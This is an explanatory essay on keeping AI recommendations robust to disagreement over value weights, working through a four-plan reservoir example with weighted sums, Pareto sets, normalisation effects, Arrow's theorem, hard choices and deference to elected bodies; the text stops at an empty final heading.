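# Making AI recommendations robust to disagreement over value weights

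## How a single score can settle a dispute about values

An AI advisor is an AI system that recommends a course of action to people who then decide. Examples are a program that proposes how much water to release from a reservoir and a chatbot that a council officer asks to compare housing schemes. Most of these decisions have several objectives, such as supplying the town with water, keeping the river healthy and keeping bills low. The objectives conflict, and people who agree on every fact can still disagree about which matters more.

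A common way to get one recommendation from several objectives is to combine them into a single score, called the weighted objective. The analyst gives each objective a value weight, a number for how much it counts relative to the others. For each option, the analyst multiplies the result on each objective by that objective's weight and adds up the products. The analyst then recommends the option with the highest score. The procedure is quick and consistent, and anyone with a spreadsheet can check the arithmetic. But the analyst needs the weights first, and measuring the options' effects won't supply them.

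### Four plans for a reservoir

Suppose a town has to choose among four plans for running its reservoir. Its engineers score each plan from 0 to 100 on water supply and on river health, where higher is better. The weights on these two values add up to 1, so a supply weight of 0.6 leaves 0.4 for the river.

| Plan | Water supply | River health | Score at supply weight 0.6 | Score at supply weight 0.5 |
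|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 62 | 55 |
| B | 65 | 50 | 59 | 57.5 |
| C | 45 | 80 | 59 | 62.5 |
| D | 60 | 45 | 54 | 52.5 |

Plan A's score at a supply weight of 0.6 is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 20 = 62, the highest in its column, so an advisor with that weight recommends A. An advisor with a supply weight of 0.5 recommends C. These are very different plans. Going from A to C costs the town 45 points of water supply and brings the river 60 points of health. At equal weights, 60 beats 45. At a supply weight of 0.6, each point of supply is worth one and a half points of river health, so the 45 lost points count for as much as 67.5, and A stays in front. The recommendation switches at a supply weight of 4/7, or about 0.57. (Plan B, the obvious compromise, comes first at neither weight, because weighted sums can pass over a compromise whatever the weights are.)

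Suppose the water company consults the advisor that uses a weight of 0.6, and the local anglers consult the one that uses 0.5. Each side gets one answer. The company doesn't learn that C was three points behind, and the anglers don't learn that their answer depends on a weight. When they meet, they will probably suspect each other's hydrology, although both advisors worked from the same table and differed only in a weight that neither side has seen. Using 0.5 means counting a point of supply and a point of river health as equally important, which the company denies, so it has no reason to accept 0.5 as neutral.

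A town can reasonably prefer A. Its council could debate the matter, vote for a supply weight of 0.6 and answer for it at the next election. But if the software comes with the weight already set, *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes the problem as one of authority, because where people disagree about norms and no theory can settle the matter, norms built into an AI may give some people illegitimate authority over others.

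### Where the weight sits in different kinds of AI

An optimiser is a program that searches the options for the one with the highest weighted objective. Somebody enters the weight, say 0.6, and anyone with access to the settings can read it.

A reinforcement-learning policy is harder to inspect. It is a rule for acting that a computer learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator that returns a numerical reward after each step. If the reward is a weighted sum of water supply and river health, the value weights shape the policy during training. The trained policy turns today's reservoir level and the time of year into an amount of water to release, and the number 0.6 need not appear anywhere in it. An operator who wants to know the weight has to ask the developers, and changing it will usually require a new round of training.

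Developers train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, on large amounts of text and then on people's judgements of its answers, and they may never write down a number for what a river is worth. The model's recommendations can still lean one way. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) cites a finding by Mazeika and colleagues (2025) that language models show highly concentrated political values, with coherent and biased preferences about which policies to adopt. Some developers steer their models with written principles instead of numbers, an approach called constitutional AI. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that the system must still decide in each case which principle takes priority, and that the principles themselves cannot settle this. For example, a document can include both "keep the taps running" and "protect the river", but a model that recommends plan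 A has put one ahead of the other.

### Deep uncertainty

Planners of dams, coasts and power grids met this difficulty before AI developers did, and they have a term for it. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, define deep uncertainty by three questions. It exists when analysts can't answer at least one of them, or when the people involved in the decision give conflicting answers:

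1. which models describe how the main driving forces relate to each other;
2. which probabilities to put on the key variables in those models;
3. "how to value the desirability of alternative outcomes".

Under this definition, disagreement over the value of outcomes counts as deep uncertainty, just as ignorance about the climate does. A town with a perfect weather forecast for the next fifty years would still face deep uncertainty if the water company and the anglers could not agree on what the river is worth. But rainfall in 2050 will be a particular amount, and research can narrow the range before then, whereas no measurement will ever establish the right supply weight. People may change their minds about the weight after an argument or a drought, but that is different from narrowing an estimate, and a method that works well for unknown rainfall may not work for disputed values.

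It is also easy to leave values out of the definition of deep uncertainty. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013), a short brief for policymakers, defines deep uncertainty by the parties' ignorance or disagreement about models and likelihoods, and doesn't mention the value of outcomes. The omission may only be for brevity, but it fits the brief's main example, in which the climate varies under a fixed standard of success.

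### How robust decision making reversed the order

Robust decision making is a set of methods for choosing under deep uncertainty. It was developed at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, and grew out of an argument about war games. In the early 1980s RAND was doing a lot of work on computer simulations of combat. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 and a British fleet set off for the South Atlantic, colleagues who distrusted the simulations dared the modellers to forecast the war. The modellers declined, saying that their models were meant to give insight. The sceptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody could trust the models' forecasts.

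Steven Bankes proposed exploratory modelling in 1993. Each run of a model full of guesses shows how the world would behave if those guesses were right, though the model can't stand in for the real world. So the analyst runs it many times with different guesses and looks for patterns across the results. Ten years later Bankes, Lempert and Popper built a method for long-term policy on this idea.

Lempert and colleagues contrast this approach with an older procedure they call "predict-then-act". Analysts forecast the consequences of each option, put a value on every consequence, weight it by its probability and choose the option with the best average. Lempert and colleagues grant that where its assumptions hold, this is the only logically consistent way to decide. But it assumes widely agreed values and likelihoods, which the parties have to supply at the start. In a political fight they have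 good reason not to, and Lempert and colleagues expect each side to pick the probabilities that favour the policy it already wants. The same temptation must exist for value weights, which are even harder to check.

Robust decision making starts with a plan and identifies the assumptions under which it would fail. The 2013 brief describes how RAND did this for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California whose 2005 plan had ignored climate change. Analysts tested the plan against 200 combinations of assumptions about the climate, the cost of imported water, the use of water-saving technology and the agency's success in meeting its goals. The plan failed in 120 of them, which by the agency's standard meant a total cost at least 20 percent above the best estimate. A statistical search through the runs found that costs were high when rainfall fell by a tenth or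 more, the amount soaking into the aquifers fell by at least 3 percent, and climate change affected imported water more than expected, all at the same time. The agency could then discuss how to prepare for that combination without first agreeing on a forecast. It chose early work on recycling and storage plus a review every five years, which left 25 high-cost cases. However, the agency set the cost standard itself, and no run varied it. Households that a shortage would affect first might have chosen a different standard.

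The brief's other case is the 2007 debate in the US Congress over whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury both estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that without it, future Congresses would pay uninsured property owners nothing after a large attack. RAND varied that payment from 0 to 100 percent of the losses, along with 16 other uncertain quantities, and found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money at almost any level above zero. The zero was a guess about politicians, not a value weight. But as an unexamined number within a calculation, it determined the answer to a public question, as the 0.6 does for the reservoir, until people could see the results for other values.

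### The basic tools

The reservoir plans are enough to explain most of the vocabulary that these methods share.

The Pareto set contains the options that can't be improved on one objective without doing worse on another. It includes plans A, B and C but not D, because B is better than D for both the supply and the river. The town can therefore drop D without settling anything about values. Pareto exploration means showing people the whole set, with its trade-offs, before anyone commits to a weight.

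A performance threshold is the lowest level of an objective that a party will accept. If the company insists on at least 60 for supply and the anglers on at least 50 for the river, only plan B meets both thresholds, though neither advisor recommended it.

The table gives each plan one pair of scores, as if everyone knew how much rain would fall. In practice, analysts test an option in many futures, each a simulated combination of uncertain conditions, such as a run of dry years together with a fast-growing population. Robustness is how well an option performs across many futures. Analysts have to state how they measure it because different measures can rank the same options differently.

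Regret is the gap between an option's result and the best result available under the same future and value weights. At a supply weight of 0.5, plan A has a regret of 62.5 − 55 = 7.5 points. The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Scenario discovery is a search through many simulated cases for simple conditions under which an option does badly, like the search that found the three conditions in California.

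All of this depends on the problem framing, which is the choice of objectives, measures, options and uncertainties to include in an analysis. The reservoir table, for example, has no column for water bills, so even fair value weights cannot make bills affect the result.

### What an advisor would have to do

Lempert and colleagues varied values in their own demonstration, which studied growth and pollution over the twenty-first century. They used a simple computer model that divided the world into a rich North and a poorer South and calculated income per head, longevity and the capacity of the environment to support people. They scored each simulated future in four ways, loosely modelled on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which was then a weighted sum of income, education and longevity. One score counted only income and longevity in the North, and another counted them for the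 whole world, weighted by population. The other two, also for the North and the world, gave environmental losses the same weight as gains in income and longevity. A robust policy had to keep its regret small across many futures and across the different scores.

The policy that did best set near-term milestones for pollution and relaxed them if they proved too costly. It did badly in 51 of 2,278 futures. The best alternative enforced its milestones regardless of cost. Nobody could say how probable the 51 futures were, so the team calculated how probable someone would have to think they were for the alternative to be the better choice. They would have to think each one nearly ten times as likely as any other future. Readers could compare that figure with their own beliefs.

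An advisor could treat value weights in the same way. For the reservoir, it would report that plan A ranks first for anyone who values a point of supply at more than one and a third points of river health, and plan C for anyone who values it at less. That advice still fits in one sentence, and it shows the company and the anglers what they disagree about. In the 2003 study, the people concerned did not set the weights. Researchers chose all four scores, RAND experts stood in for the stakeholders, and Lempert and colleagues say they cannot claim that the scores represent the values of actual individuals.

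Pareto exploration, regret analysis and scenario discovery would keep an AI advisor from burying value choices in a single objective if those choices were visible, the people they affect could change them, and the advisor reported how far its advice depends on them. An advisor can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. An optimiser that prints "supply weight: 0.6" on the last page of its output has made the choice visible, but the anglers still can't change it. A slider would let them change it. But if they move it from 0.60 to 0.58, the optimiser still recommends plan A, and they may well conclude that the weight makes no difference, even though moving it to 0.57 would have produced plan C.

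## What theory shows about weighted sums and Pareto sets

The recommendation changes only once along the slider, at a supply weight of 4/7, and no slider position produces plan B. Both facts follow from the formula for the weighted objective.

Write an option's results as v₁ to v_d, one number for each of d objectives, and the value weights as w₁ to w_d, all positive and adding up to 1. The weighted objective is

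u = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d.

With a supply weight of w, the four reservoir plans score as follows:

- Plan A: 90w + 20(1 − w) = 20 + 70w
- Plan B: 65w + 50(1 − w) = 50 + 15w
- Plan C: 45w + 80(1 − w) = 80 − 35w
- Plan D: 60w + 45(1 − w) = 45 + 15w

Plan A beats C when 20 + 70w is more than 80 − 35w, which happens when w is above 4/7 (about 0.571). Plan B beats A only when w is below 6/11 (about 0.545), and it beats C only when w is above 0.6. No value of w meets both conditions, so B never comes first. B comes closest at w = 4/7, where A and C both score 60 and B scores about 58.6.

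Pareto dominance is defined without weights. One option, v, dominates another, v′, if it does at least as well on every objective (vᵢ ≥ v′ᵢ for every i) and better on at least one (vᵢ > v′ᵢ for some i). Plan B dominates D and nothing dominates B, so B is in the Pareto set, which contains every undominated plan. An advisor that maximises a weighted objective can only ever recommend two of the three plans in this set.

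### Why no weight leads to plan B

Picture each plan as a point on a chart, with supply along the bottom and river health up the side. All points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Lines further out have higher scores, so finding the best plan amounts to sliding the line outwards until only one plan still touches it. That plan is always a corner of the convex hull, the shape a string would make if someone pulled it tight around all the points. Between A and C the string runs straight. At a supply of 65 it passes through a river score of 53.3, and plan B, with 50, lies just inside. If B had a river score of 55, it would stick out past the string and win at supply weights between about 0.556 and 0.583. (With more objectives the line becomes a flat surface, and Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment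 Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, use the same geometry to criticise fixed weights in the training of language models.)

The town could also do without B by running plan A in four years out of nine and plan C in the other five. Average supply would then be 65, the same as under B, and average river health would be 53.3, which is better. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) points out that such mixtures can replace every option that a weighted sum misses. On this view, the town loses nothing when its advisor passes over B.

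But the reply works only if people care about averages. A river kept at 20 for four years may have no fish left in the other five. Hayes and colleagues distinguish between valuing a policy's average results over many runs and valuing each run's result before taking the average. The two methods always agree for a weighted sum. They disagree for the anglers' performance threshold of 50, since the mixture passes on average but fails in every year of plan A. Hayes and colleagues also give cases where a random mixture is unacceptable, such as choosing a patient's medicine by lot, or a reservoir policy with some chance of opening the gates and draining the lake. And some choices, such as whether to build a dam, can't alternate from year to year.

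A weighted sum fits some decisions. Hayes and colleagues give the example of goods traded on an open market, where prices set the weights. The method works poorly when a party has a minimum it won't trade away. No weight on supply can express the two thresholds that only plan B meets, so an analyst who asks the parties only for their weights rules out answers stated as minimums.

Planners can instead find B by keeping only the plans with a river score of at least 50 and choosing the one with the most water. *A Multiobjective Water Allocation Model for Economic Efficiency and Environmental Sustainability* (2026) uses a related but more elaborate method, which moves one objective into the constraints and optimises the other. The method found Pareto-optimal allocations between farm income and environmental harm, as long as the search started from a good enough guess.

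### Units and ranges act as weights

Hayes and colleagues define a value weight as the amount that one unit of an objective adds to the score. A weight of 0.6 on supply therefore means nothing until someone defines the unit of supply. If the engineers reported supply in litres and river health in fish per kilometre, supply would dominate the score at almost any weight.

The usual remedy is to normalise, which means rescaling each objective to a common range. A popular method gives 0 to the worst result among the options and 100 to the best. Plan A then gets 100 for supply and 0 for the river, and plan C gets 0 and 100. At a supply weight of 0.55, A wins by 55 to 45. On the engineers' original scale, C wins with the same weight, by 60.75 to 58.5. The results differ because normalising stretches a 45-point spread in supply and a 60-point spread in river health to the same length, which makes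 each original point of supply worth a third more relative to the river. A weight of 0.55 on the normalised scale is therefore equivalent to about 0.62 on the original one.

A further problem is that the range depends on which options are on the list. In the rescaled version with a supply weight of 0.45, C beats A by 55 to 45. Suppose we add plan E, which scores 60 for supply and 0 for the river. Plan B dominates E, so no one would choose it. But the worst river score is now 0 instead of 20, which raises A's rescaled river score from 0 to 25 and its total to 58.75. C stays at 55, so adding E changes the recommendation from C to A.

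Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer (2013), in *Clarifying the debate on selection methods for engineering*, give a similar example with equal weights throughout. Three designs for a production process are scored on yield, safety, controllability and revenue. On a five-point scale from inadequate to excellent, the first design wins with 14 points against 13 and 11. If the team instead gives three points to the best design on each criterion, two to the next and one to the worst, the second design wins with 9 points against 8 and 7. Jacobs and colleagues add that normalising only moves the problem of comparing unlike criteria from the weighting step to the normalising step.

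Asking about concrete amounts avoids most of this problem. People can answer "Would the town accept a fall in supply from 90 to 45 to raise the river from 20 to 80?" without knowing how the software scales either quantity. An advisor that prints only "supply weight: 0.55" omits the scale, which is also part of the value choice because the same weight can support either plan under different scales.

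### Returning a set of options

Multi-objective search avoids setting weights in advance. A common kind, the evolutionary algorithm, starts with a batch of candidate plans, scores each separately on every objective, discards those that others dominate, and makes new candidates by altering and combining the rest. After many rounds, the remaining plans approximate the Pareto set.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning does something similar for policies. The simulator returns a list of rewards after each step, one for each objective, instead of a single number. A policy's value is then also a list:

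V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …].

Here E means the average over possible runs, each r is the list of rewards at one step, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If one policy is higher on supply and another on river health, neither ranks above the other until somebody adds a preference. Developers who build the Pareto set by training one policy for each of a hundred different weights get only the corners of the convex hull. On the reservoir, they would get A and C many times over and never B.

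Hayes and colleagues contrast this with the usual way of designing a reward, in which engineers guess at the weights, train a policy, look at how it behaves, and adjust the weights until the behaviour seems acceptable. The engineers see only the few trade-offs they happened to try. In two studies of clutch control, the first team found an acceptable policy with a single reward, and a later team found better ones by comparing several ways of trading speed against smoothness. Engineers are also guessing at someone else's preferences, such as those of the government responsible for the reservoir. The effect of a weight is also hard to predict, since doubling the weight on electricity output doesn't necessarily double the electricity.

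Separate scores also make disagreements easier to locate. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that breaks a vase. With a single score, it can report only that swerving would have lowered its score by 3.451 points. With separate scores, it can report that swerving would have removed nearly all the risk to the vase and raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5 percent. The owner can then dispute the estimate about the dog, or accept it and decide that the vase mattered more. A single score combines errors in the estimates with errors in the weights, so the owner can't tell them apart.

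Hayes and colleagues describe six situations in which developers might want a multi-objective system. They differ in what anyone knows about preferences, and when.

| Situation | State of preferences | Result of training | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known utility function | Known before training | One policy | Wind farm operator who has settled how to trade power against wear |
| Unknown utility function | Someone will state them after training | A set | Wind farm where the link between control and wear is poorly understood |
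| Decision support | Hard to state, but people can choose between results | A set | Reservoir with many stakeholders |
| Interactive decision support | The system asks about them during training | One policy | Journey planner |
| Dynamic utility function | They change over time | A set | Military purchasing under successive governments |
| Review and adjust | People may revise them, or the objectives, after seeing results | A set | Traffic control that affects pollution near a school |

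Decision support fits a dispute about values best. The system is trained first, then presents a set of policies for people to choose from. Nobody has to write down a weight, and a change of mind doesn't require new training. For the reservoir, Hayes and colleagues propose that the system learn the possible policies and that the choice wait until a local council or government can make a collective decision. Otherwise, they write about "the user", who has one set of preferences even if they are hard to express. Their theory doesn't cover how the company and the anglers would reach a collective decision, or whether doing so would bring weights back in. The interactive case fits such a dispute less well because it ends with a single policy fitted to the answers of whoever was asked.

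### What the set takes for granted

A Pareto set still involves value judgements, even though it uses no weights. It assumes that more of each objective is either always better or always worse, which isn't true of many things people want. Hayes and colleagues describe lakeside residents who want the water level within a certain range, high enough for boats and low enough to avoid floods. If an analyst enters "lake level" as an objective to maximise, the search will discard the moderate levels residents prefer whenever a higher level is no worse on the other objectives. The analyst has to minimise something like "days outside the range" instead, which requires someone to choose the range.

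The set also depends on which objectives are listed. Suppose plan D is dominated on the first two objectives but would mean much lower water bills. If bills are added as a third objective, no plan dominates D and it belongs in the set. If bills are left out, a household that struggles to pay them will never see the plan it would have picked. Yet discarding D may look like a purely technical step that no one could object to.

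Grouping objectives can hide one of them as effectively as omitting it. In the traffic example, the system treats pollution as one total for the area until someone looks at a map of the results and finds bad air around a school. Hayes and colleagues propose splitting the objective in two, one for the area and one for sensitive places, and computing the set again. This is sensible, but it relies on someone looking at the map and caring about the school.

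### The cost of keeping everything

Adding an objective can never remove an option from the Pareto set, except where two options tie on everything else, and it usually adds some. If results on different objectives were independent, one plan would beat another on both of two objectives a quarter of the time, but on all five of five objectives only one time in 32, so hardly any plans would be discarded. In *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023) put the size of the set for a problem with five objectives in the order of hundreds, and say that people can find even three or four objectives overwhelming.

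Osika and colleagues surveyed tools for comparing options on many objectives and found no standard procedure. The most common chart has a vertical axis for each objective and a line across them for each option, but with hundreds of options the lines are hard to tell apart. Scatter plots of two objectives at a time are easier to read, but four objectives need six plots and ten need 45. Software can reduce many objectives to two or three dimensions, but this distorts the distances between options. Other tools sort the options into clusters or look for simple rules that separate good options from bad ones.

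The design of these aids can also affect which plans get attention. A clustering program that shows the council eight typical plans out of 400 has to measure the distance between plans on a common scale, so normalisation can influence which plans the council sees. Highlighting the best plan for each single objective draws attention to extreme plans, which Osika and colleagues warn may not be the most suitable.

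For these reasons, Hayes and colleagues don't recommend computing the whole Pareto set by default. They would first collect whatever is known about the user's preferences and use it to shrink the set. This works well for one user with a fixed budget. In a dispute, one side may reject the preferences that are treated as known, and using them to shrink the set would decide part of the dispute in advance.

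Large Pareto sets are still hard to interpret, but computing them is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Kasprzyk, Reed and Hadka (2015), in *Battling Arrow's Paradox to Discover Robust Water Management Alternatives*, tested an evolutionary algorithm called Borg on a water planning problem in the Lower Rio Grande Valley of Texas. Adding objectives could make the search more efficient and more reliable, contrary to what most people in the field assumed. In the underlying case, described in Kasprzyk (2010), a single city plans its purchases on a water market over ten years, with up to six objectives, in a region where irrigation takes 85 percent of the water.

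### The argument from Arrow's theorem

Kasprzyk and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for keeping objectives separate. They argue that when planners combine several measures into one, by weighting them or grouping similar ones, a few of the measures will determine the design in ways that no one intended or can predict. They derive this from a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950.

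Arrow's theorem is about turning individual rankings into a group ranking. With three or more options and at least two people, no method can meet all of these conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* sets out in detail:

1. It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. It always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
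4. There is no person whose preferences always prevail.
5. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

To apply the theorem to planning, one treats each objective as a voter that ranks the options. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong, using test results for language models. On a set of logic questions, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, Qwen1.5 was the fastest and GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers. With each measure counted as one vote, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, all by two to one, so there was no overall winner.

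A weighted sum breaks Arrow's fifth condition because it uses the size of each lead as well as the order. If plan A's supply score drops from 90 to 70, A still ranks first on supply and last on the river, but at a supply weight of 0.6 its total falls from 62 to 50 and C overtakes it with 59. It should break this condition, because a town has good reason to treat a lead of 45 points differently from a lead of 25. With fixed units and positive weights, the weighted sum meets the other four conditions. Scott and Antonsson (1999), in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making*, concluded that the theorem has only indirect application to engineering design.

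Jacobs and colleagues show that measuring each objective more precisely isn't generally enough to escape the impossibility result, versions of which hold even when the measurements record sizes as well as order. The impossibility disappears once the scales are comparable, meaning that a point on one has a stated relation to a point on another. Positive quantities with a true zero are an exception, because multiplying them gives a ranking that stays the same under any change of units, though the choice to multiply them, and to what powers, is also a value judgement. Jacobs and colleagues doubt that engineers can often establish comparability, since some people think safety or the survival of a species should never be traded for anything else. Anyone who sets a value weight is claiming that the scales are comparable. The mathematics shows that somebody must make a judgement of this kind to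 get a complete ranking, which supports part of what Kasprzyk and colleagues want, but it doesn't show that the judgement will have unpredictable effects.

Two of Arrow's other conditions are also less compelling for objectives than for people. Hayes and colleagues object to treating objectives as voters, because one objective may matter more than another. Arrow's condition against dictators prevents one voter from always getting their way, but a rule that always puts dam safety first may be good engineering. Arrow's first condition, that a method must handle every possible ranking, is doubtful too. Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, considers scientific theories judged by fixed criteria such as fit and simplicity, and argues that there is no reason to demand this when the criteria already determine the rankings. The same applies to four known plans judged by two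 agreed measures. Morreau adds that related theorems need only a sufficiently varied range of rankings, so this objection alone doesn't remove the problem.

How often majority voting produces cycles depends on the objectives. In Gordienko and colleagues' tests, voting among three measures of accuracy always gave a consistent ranking, while voting among one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency did so in about 81 percent of cases. Planning objectives normally conflict, so the lower figure is more relevant, although it comes from comparing small groups of language models. They also averaged each model's ranks across the measures, which avoids cycles, and found that adding one weak model could reverse the order of two others near the top. Adding Plan E similarly changed the reservoir's rank by altering the normalisation.

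The argument therefore holds for methods that use only rankings, and scales that depend on the list of options are flawed because they violate Arrow's fifth condition. But the argument fails for a weighted sum whose units and weights are fixed and declared. Kasprzyk and colleagues also found in the Texas case that formulations with fewer, combined objectives biased the advice. That finding supports their recommendation better than the theorem does, because it concerns the kind of aggregation planners use.

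A Pareto set avoids Arrow's result by giving up the second condition and leaving A, B and C unranked. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if a method may leave options unranked in this way but meets Arrow's other conditions, there must be a group whose members can each block any ranking they oppose and can together impose any ranking they share. In a Pareto set, that group is the full list of objectives. Each new objective adds a veto, so the set grows. An objective left off the list has no veto.

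When the council votes on the three plans, Arrow's theorem applies in its original form because the voters are people. Majority voting may still avoid a cycle. The plans run from most water to most river, with B in the middle. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of members produces a consistent ranking if each member has a favourite and likes the other plans less the further they are from it in this order. Suppose one member ranks the plans A, B, C, another C, B, A, and a third B, A, C. Plan B, which no supply weight could select, then beats each of the others by two votes to one.

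## Whether choosing from a Pareto set brings the weighting back

A Pareto set leaves the town with three plans, and its reservoir can follow only one. *The Specification Trap* builds an objection to multi-objective methods on this point. It starts from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values, such as liberty and equality, have no common measure. For Berlin this is a fact about the values themselves, so no amount of research will supply the missing measure, and any single score misrepresents them. The paper grants that a Pareto set is a real improvement on a single score, because it can leave two options unranked. The objection then runs as follows:

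1. At the moment of action, the system must select one option from the set.
2. It can do this by an implicit weighting, by an arbitrary tie-break or by deferring to a person.
3. An implicit weighting relies on the common measure that Berlin denied.
4. An arbitrary tie-break gives up the claim that the choice follows anyone's values.
5. Deferring to a person on every decision doesn't scale. It also runs into David Hume's point that facts alone never establish what ought to be done, since a council's choice of plan A is only a fact about the council.

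Multi-objective methods therefore postpone the weighing of values rather than remove it. But postponing the choice can change who makes it and what they know at the time, so each of the three ways of choosing is worth examining.

### What a choice implies about weights

Suppose the council picks plan A. If it was maximising a weighted sum, its weight on supply must be above 4/7, but the choice doesn't show whether that weight was 0.6 or 0.95.

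Now suppose the council picks plan B, which no weight selects. By preferring B to A, it gives up 25 points of supply for 30 points of river health, so it values a point of supply at no more than 1.2 points of river health. By preferring B to C, it gives up 30 points of river health to keep 20 points of supply, so it values a point of supply at 1.5 points of river health or more. No constant rate fits both preferences, but they are consistent if the council thinks a point of supply matters more as supply gets scarcer.

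A defender of the objection can fairly answer that the council has still compared supply with river health. But ranking three plans commits the council to much less than adopting a weight of 0.6, which would also settle every later dispute scored on the same scales. The difference shrinks when a system makes thousands of choices without supervision, because the pattern of its choices then affects people much as a weight would.

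### Recognising a hard choice

Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. The usual test is to improve one option slightly. For example, a councillor who is torn between A and C learns that A would score 91 on supply instead of 90. If she had judged the plans equal, the extra point should tip her towards A, so if she is still torn, she hadn't judged them equal.

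Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that AI agents designed as optimisers can't recognise hard choices, and calls this the identification problem. A weighted objective always scores one option higher or declares a tie. A Pareto set doesn't help, because it keeps both options whenever each is better than the other in some respect. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are both in the Pareto set, though nobody finds it hard to choose between them.

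Wang thinks this problem is solvable, at least in principle. The proposal draws on the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. The system would contain several objectives, each with slightly different but permissible weights, and it would report a preference between two options only when every objective ranked the same one higher.

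The three members of a panel might give supply weights of 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6. All three score plan A above plan D, so the panel can rank the two plans even though neither Pareto-dominates the other. The first two members prefer plan C to plan A, and the third prefers A. Adding a point of supply to A changes none of these preferences, so the pair passes the small-improvement test and the system reports a hard choice.

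Wang proposes this but has not built it. Its weak point is the choice of panel. With weights of 0.50, 0.53 and 0.56, all the members would rank C first, and the company would not learn that the choice was close. The members are also weighted sums, so none can rank plan B first.

Language models readily describe a choice as hard, so they need separate treatment. Wang argues that they are predicting what people write about choices and aren't weighing the options themselves. More training data wouldn't easily fix this, because if someone picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday, you can't tell from the record whether they preferred Lisbon, picked it at random or talked themselves into it.

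### Resolving one

The second problem is what an AI agent may do once it has recognised a hard choice. Wang uses "resolve" to mean coming to prefer one option by deliberating, without learning new facts. The standard example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. If he decided to fight after thinking it through, he also changed what he cared about most. A coin toss would have selected an option without resolving the choice, because he would have been as torn as before.

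An AI agent would have to revise its own objectives in a similar way. Wang knows of no technology that allows this. Even systems that modify their own rewards follow learning rules that people wrote for their own purposes, so Wang finds resolution harder than identification. It is also unclear whether agents should have this ability. An agent that rewrites its objectives might drift from its users' aims, and it would be harder to interpret. But the ability may be useful when a person is too slow and a coin toss is inappropriate.

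Wang writes about systems that make decisions and explicitly excludes those that advise. The resolution problem mostly disappears for an AI advisor, because the council can resolve hard choices itself. The identification problem remains, because an advisor that can't recognise a hard choice will present it to the council as an easy one.

### Handing the choice to people with standing

Postponing the choice can move it from whoever wrote the software to someone with the standing to make it, such as an elected council or, on the Colorado River, the US Secretary of the Interior. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* explains why this might matter. Since no theory can settle which values are correct, defenders of democratic approaches look instead for a political justification, in which the people affected have a say. This also answers the point from Hume, because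 a vote for plan A can help justify the choice politically without showing that A is morally right.

According to the same paper, those defenders still have to show that an AI's built-in values can coerce its users, that such coercion would be illegitimate, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that deferring to experts could not prevent the problem. The first claim is doubtful when the council can ignore the AI's advice, but less doubtful if the council never sees the alternatives.

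Consulting people doesn't by itself give them authority. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), a summary by the research group MINT, reports Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov's conclusion that crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and constitutional AI all fail to make morally controversial outputs legitimate. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment* replies that these techniques put values into a system but leave open who chooses those values. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) similarly distinguishes a system that offers varied outputs from one whose users have authority over the problem framing, the method of aggregation, and revision and appeal. A council that can choose among A, B and C but can't add a column for water bills has varied outputs without that authority.

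How well deferring to people scales depends on how often they have to choose. A town council might choose a reservoir plan once in ten years, which is manageable. But a self-driving car selects a new path at every time step, and Wang agrees that handing each hard choice to the driver would be dangerous and defeat the purpose of the car.

In an intermediate case, people can choose a rule and let software apply it. Wang describes a study in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers in the United States. One policy ranked patients nationwide by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. The researchers plotted the trade-offs among deaths, regional differences in access and transport distance, and left the choice to the policy community. Once that community adopts a rule, software can rank the candidates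 for every liver without further human input.

This deals with much of the scaling objection, but the distance penalty is itself a value weight, and it now applies to every patient. It differs from a hidden weight of 0.6 because policymakers could see its consequences before adopting it. They also need to be able to change it. *The Specification Trap* mainly criticizes specifications that nobody updates once the system is running, and it accepts that a closed specification is often adequate for a bounded tool under outside monitoring.

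The charge still applies where decisions are frequent and no simple rule covers them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a machine that can act, do nothing or defer to a person, and that may treat options as incomparable. If the person is rational, neither of the other two options ever dominates deferring. The paper predicts that such a machine will defer more often, because it has several utilities to estimate instead of one. But if the person makes mistakes and the machine has no uncertainty, deferring is always dominated. Letting a machine treat options as incomparable therefore gives people more work, which helps only if they do it well.

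### Choosing without agreed weights

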